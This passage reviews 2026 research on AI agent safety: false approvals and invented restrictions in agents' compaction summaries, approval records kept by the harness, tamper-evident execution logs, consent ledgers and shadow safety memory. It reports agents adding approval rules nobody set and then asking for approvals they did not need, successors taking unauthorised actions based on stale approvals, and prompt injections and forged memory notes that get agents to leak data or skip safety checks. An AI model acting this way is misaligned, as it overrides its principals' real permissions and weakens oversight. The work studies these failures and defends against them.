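A summary can also add a permission or rule that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for both in the handoff summaries that agents wrote for themselves during invented tasks involving customer records, reports and code. Chu checked the summaries against each task's ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. After compaction, a new instance of the agent, the successor, received the summary but not the original request.

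A program flagged suspicious sentences in the summaries, and two AI readers checked the flagged summaries. In one set of new tasks, the readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, both small models. They confirmed a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the unflagged summaries, and two people who rechecked a sample found more errors than the AI readers had.

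Of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced in the held-out tasks, 18 followed a real approval that somebody had later withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve. In one case, an approver allowed the agent to rename a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary still listed the approval, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs.

To see whether such sentences affected the successor, Chu replaced the false approval with neutral filler and restarted the successor from the same point. Across two sets of replays, this reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. Chu combined those sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Successors that received the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorised actions in the first 120 runs and four in the later 48.

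Invented restrictions mostly waste time, because the successor asks for approvals it doesn't need. Removing them had no reliable effect on how often successors asked. In the test Chu planned in advance, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the invented restriction. Most of these restrictions arose after the agent had asked for permission to act on the wrong target and the system had refused. In the summary, this refusal became a general need for approval, and deleting that sentence still left the successor without the right target. When Chu added the true permission to the summary, including the target, successors stopped asking most of these questions.

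A change to the system prompt prevented many of these restrictions. Chu replaced a vague statement that some actions need approval with a sentence that limited the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On held-out tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents still asked about actions that did need approval in almost the same number of runs (2,199 of 3,840, compared with 2,205 before). The change works only if the company has written down every approval it requires. It also made no significant difference to unauthorised actions, so it doesn't solve the problem of false approvals.

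Two much larger models made both kinds of error at broadly similar rates. None of their 12 false approvals led to an unauthorised action, but 11 came from the same task template, so this is weak evidence that larger models are safer.

### Keeping approvals outside the summary

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that models reviewing an agent's actions approve risky ones far more often once a claim of authorisation has lost its "unverified" label. Hu argues that a claim's verification status should be attached to it as structured data, because instructing the reviewing models to distrust unverified claims helped only some of them.

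For the payment assistant, the harness could keep its own record of every approval and limit:

```
approval A-31
    covers     make_transfer, invoice HP-207, £480
    source     employee, approval screen, 09:40
    expires    09:50
    status     used

limit L-4
    covers     all payments to harbour-plumbing
    source     employee, chat message, 12:04
    expires    when the employee lifts it
    status     active
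```

The harness writes each entry when the event happens, so the record doesn't depend on a later summary. Before each transfer, the gate reads the record and ignores the summary. The active limit blocks the £840 payment, and the used approval can't authorise it. If someone withdraws an approval, the harness changes the approval's status in the record. After compaction, the harness also adds the current entries to the model's input, so the agent doesn't waste time on payments the gate will block.

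Approvals are easy to record because they come through a separate screen, but people usually state limits in ordinary messages, which makes them harder to record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instruction to a list, which the harness attached to the summary at compaction. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions across the three kinds of history. It kept 88% of limits on actions, the kind that matters most for payments. Compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance on a test with two possible answers, to between 93% and 96%.

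Because the small model reads each user message in full, it might also list instructions from the imitation replies in a packed conversation. Nobody appears to have tested this. As described, the model only adds entries, so lifting a limit would need another mechanism. A company could avoid both problems by letting employees set and lift limits with a button and using the model only to suggest entries they may have forgotten.

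Giving the model an accurate record of its permissions can't replace the gate. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, successor agents took the unauthorised action in 53 of 142 runs. Attaching the true permissions reduced this only to 42, whereas replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1. Summaries may therefore be safest without any permissions in them, though nobody appears to have tested telling models to leave them out.

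### Checking that a step really happened

A summary or memory can also contain a false claim that the agent has completed a safety step, such as phoning a supplier to check a new bank account. An agent that relies on the claim will skip the step. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes checking such claims against a log of what actually ran. Only the trusted code that carries out the safety steps can write to the log. When the agent proposes to skip a step, other trusted code looks for an entry matching both the step and its subject, such as the supplier. If there is none, the agent has to perform the step.

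Each log entry includes a code that makes tampering detectable:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the action, x is the subject, s is the step number, and mᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's code. HMAC is a standard function that combines this information with a secret key, k, so a program without the key can't produce a valid code. Each code depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. If the chain is broken, the agent can't skip any checks.

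Rahman and Kim tested the method against an attacker who could write false notes into the agent's memory but couldn't change its code. The three tasks were adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase, and the safety step for the purchase was to confirm with the user. Without a defence, open claims that the step was complete worked every time on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Less obvious wordings worked about 98% of the time on the two GPT models and 44% on Llama. With the log, all 480 attempts on each model failed, and the check never made an agent repeat a step recorded as complete in the log.

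A filter for suspicious wording gave almost no protection against the less obvious notes and blocked about a third of legitimate skips. Repeating every safety step was as secure as using the log but saved no work.

The design nearly guarantees the log's perfect score, because a false note can't create an entry. A more informative test made the check ignore the subject, and the agent could then skip validating one source because the log had a genuine entry for another. A similar mistake in the payment assistant would let a phone call to one supplier count for all of them.

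With 1,000 entries, the check took 1.46 milliseconds, about 0.12% of the time for one model call. The check time rose to about 150 milliseconds with 100,000 entries, because the check verifies the whole chain each time.

The method protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it, and it fails if an attacker obtains the key. Its entries never expire, so a phone call from two years ago would still count as a check of the supplier's account. A payment company should add an expiry date and shouldn't use the log to skip the final approval of a transfer. The work is a preprint and the models are old, but the check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so newer models should make little difference. It should also work when a summary is mistaken, although Rahman and Kim tested only deliberate forgeries.

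### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even with accurate records, several permitted steps can together produce a forbidden result. Suppose a fraudster, posing as Harbour Plumbing, emails the company a new account number. The employee approves adding the account to the supplier file. A week later, the assistant proposes a payment to that account. The number matches the supplier file, so the transfer passes the payment rule, and the employee sees a familiar supplier on the approval screen. Neither approval screen shows both that the account number came from an email and that money is about to be sent to it.

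*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure cumulative because it isn't visible in the final action alone. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user didn't allow the agent to send.

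Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records each tool call and tracks what every file was made from. If the agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the ledger assumes that the new file may contain material from all of them. If L(z) is the set of sources behind file z, then a file z′ made after reading z₁ to zₖ satisfies:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Before an action with outside effects, the ledger compares the combined result with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". When it acts as a gate, the ledger blocks both violations and unknowns.

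The gate reduced the number of attack runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for one based on Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. A check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no extra model calls. The runs repeated only 24 attack scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 120 different scenarios would be.

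In a separate test, the complete system detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier steps. When the record was missing some tool activity, the ledger detected 51 of the 80, and if every unknown was blocked, the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks.

A person can also review the ledger's evidence. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact pending action, and a sentence describing their combined effect, which in the example is that an attachment made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The sentence doesn't label this a violation, and it links to the underlying events so that the reviewer can check them.

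Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. Each of 80 volunteers used one screen to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact call, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
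| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The last two screens contained the same facts in different arrangements, and it is uncertain whether the ledger's arrangement helped. After statistical adjustment, people who used the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who used the other screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

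Unsafe requests were far more common than in ordinary work, as in Wauters's game, so an employee would probably catch fewer. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear violations to the gate and asking a person about the unknowns, while showing them what evidence is missing. For the plumber's new account, the approval screen could show that the account number came from an email last week and that the company has never paid into the account.

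### A separate memory for safety

In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a model instead of fixed rules to connect the steps. Their system, ShadowMem, keeps a short set of safety notes separate from the agent's own memory. Before each action, a small model, Qwen3-4B, updates the notes with what has just happened, then uses them to approve or reject the action. Because the model reads these notes instead of the full history, total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

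In the main test, a user led an agent based on GPT-5.1 through tool calls that looked harmless one at a time but added up to something harmful. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. ShadowMem used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. With a similarly trained judge that read the full history, 16.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks. That judge also used almost twice as many tokens. The test set was small, though. Subtracting the training tasks from the total leaves only 18 harmless tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by more than five percentage points.

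The notes are a summary written by a model, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other summaries. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who knew the design and tried to plant false permissions in the notes, mislead the judge, or do both. The combined attack succeeded 12.5% of the time. The untrained model rejected every action in the ordinary test, including harmless ones, yet 37.5% of the combined attacks got past it.

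The ledger suits the payment assistant better than ShadowMem does. The company has a few tools, clear restrictions and records of where its data came from, so code can do most of the checking. ShadowMem might suit a general office assistant, because it can detect a suspicious combination that no written restriction covers. In one example, it recorded that a document was confidential, then that the recipient worked outside the company, and blocked the email that would have sent the document to that recipient. But its decision could depend on a message's format, and a company would have to train the model before using it.
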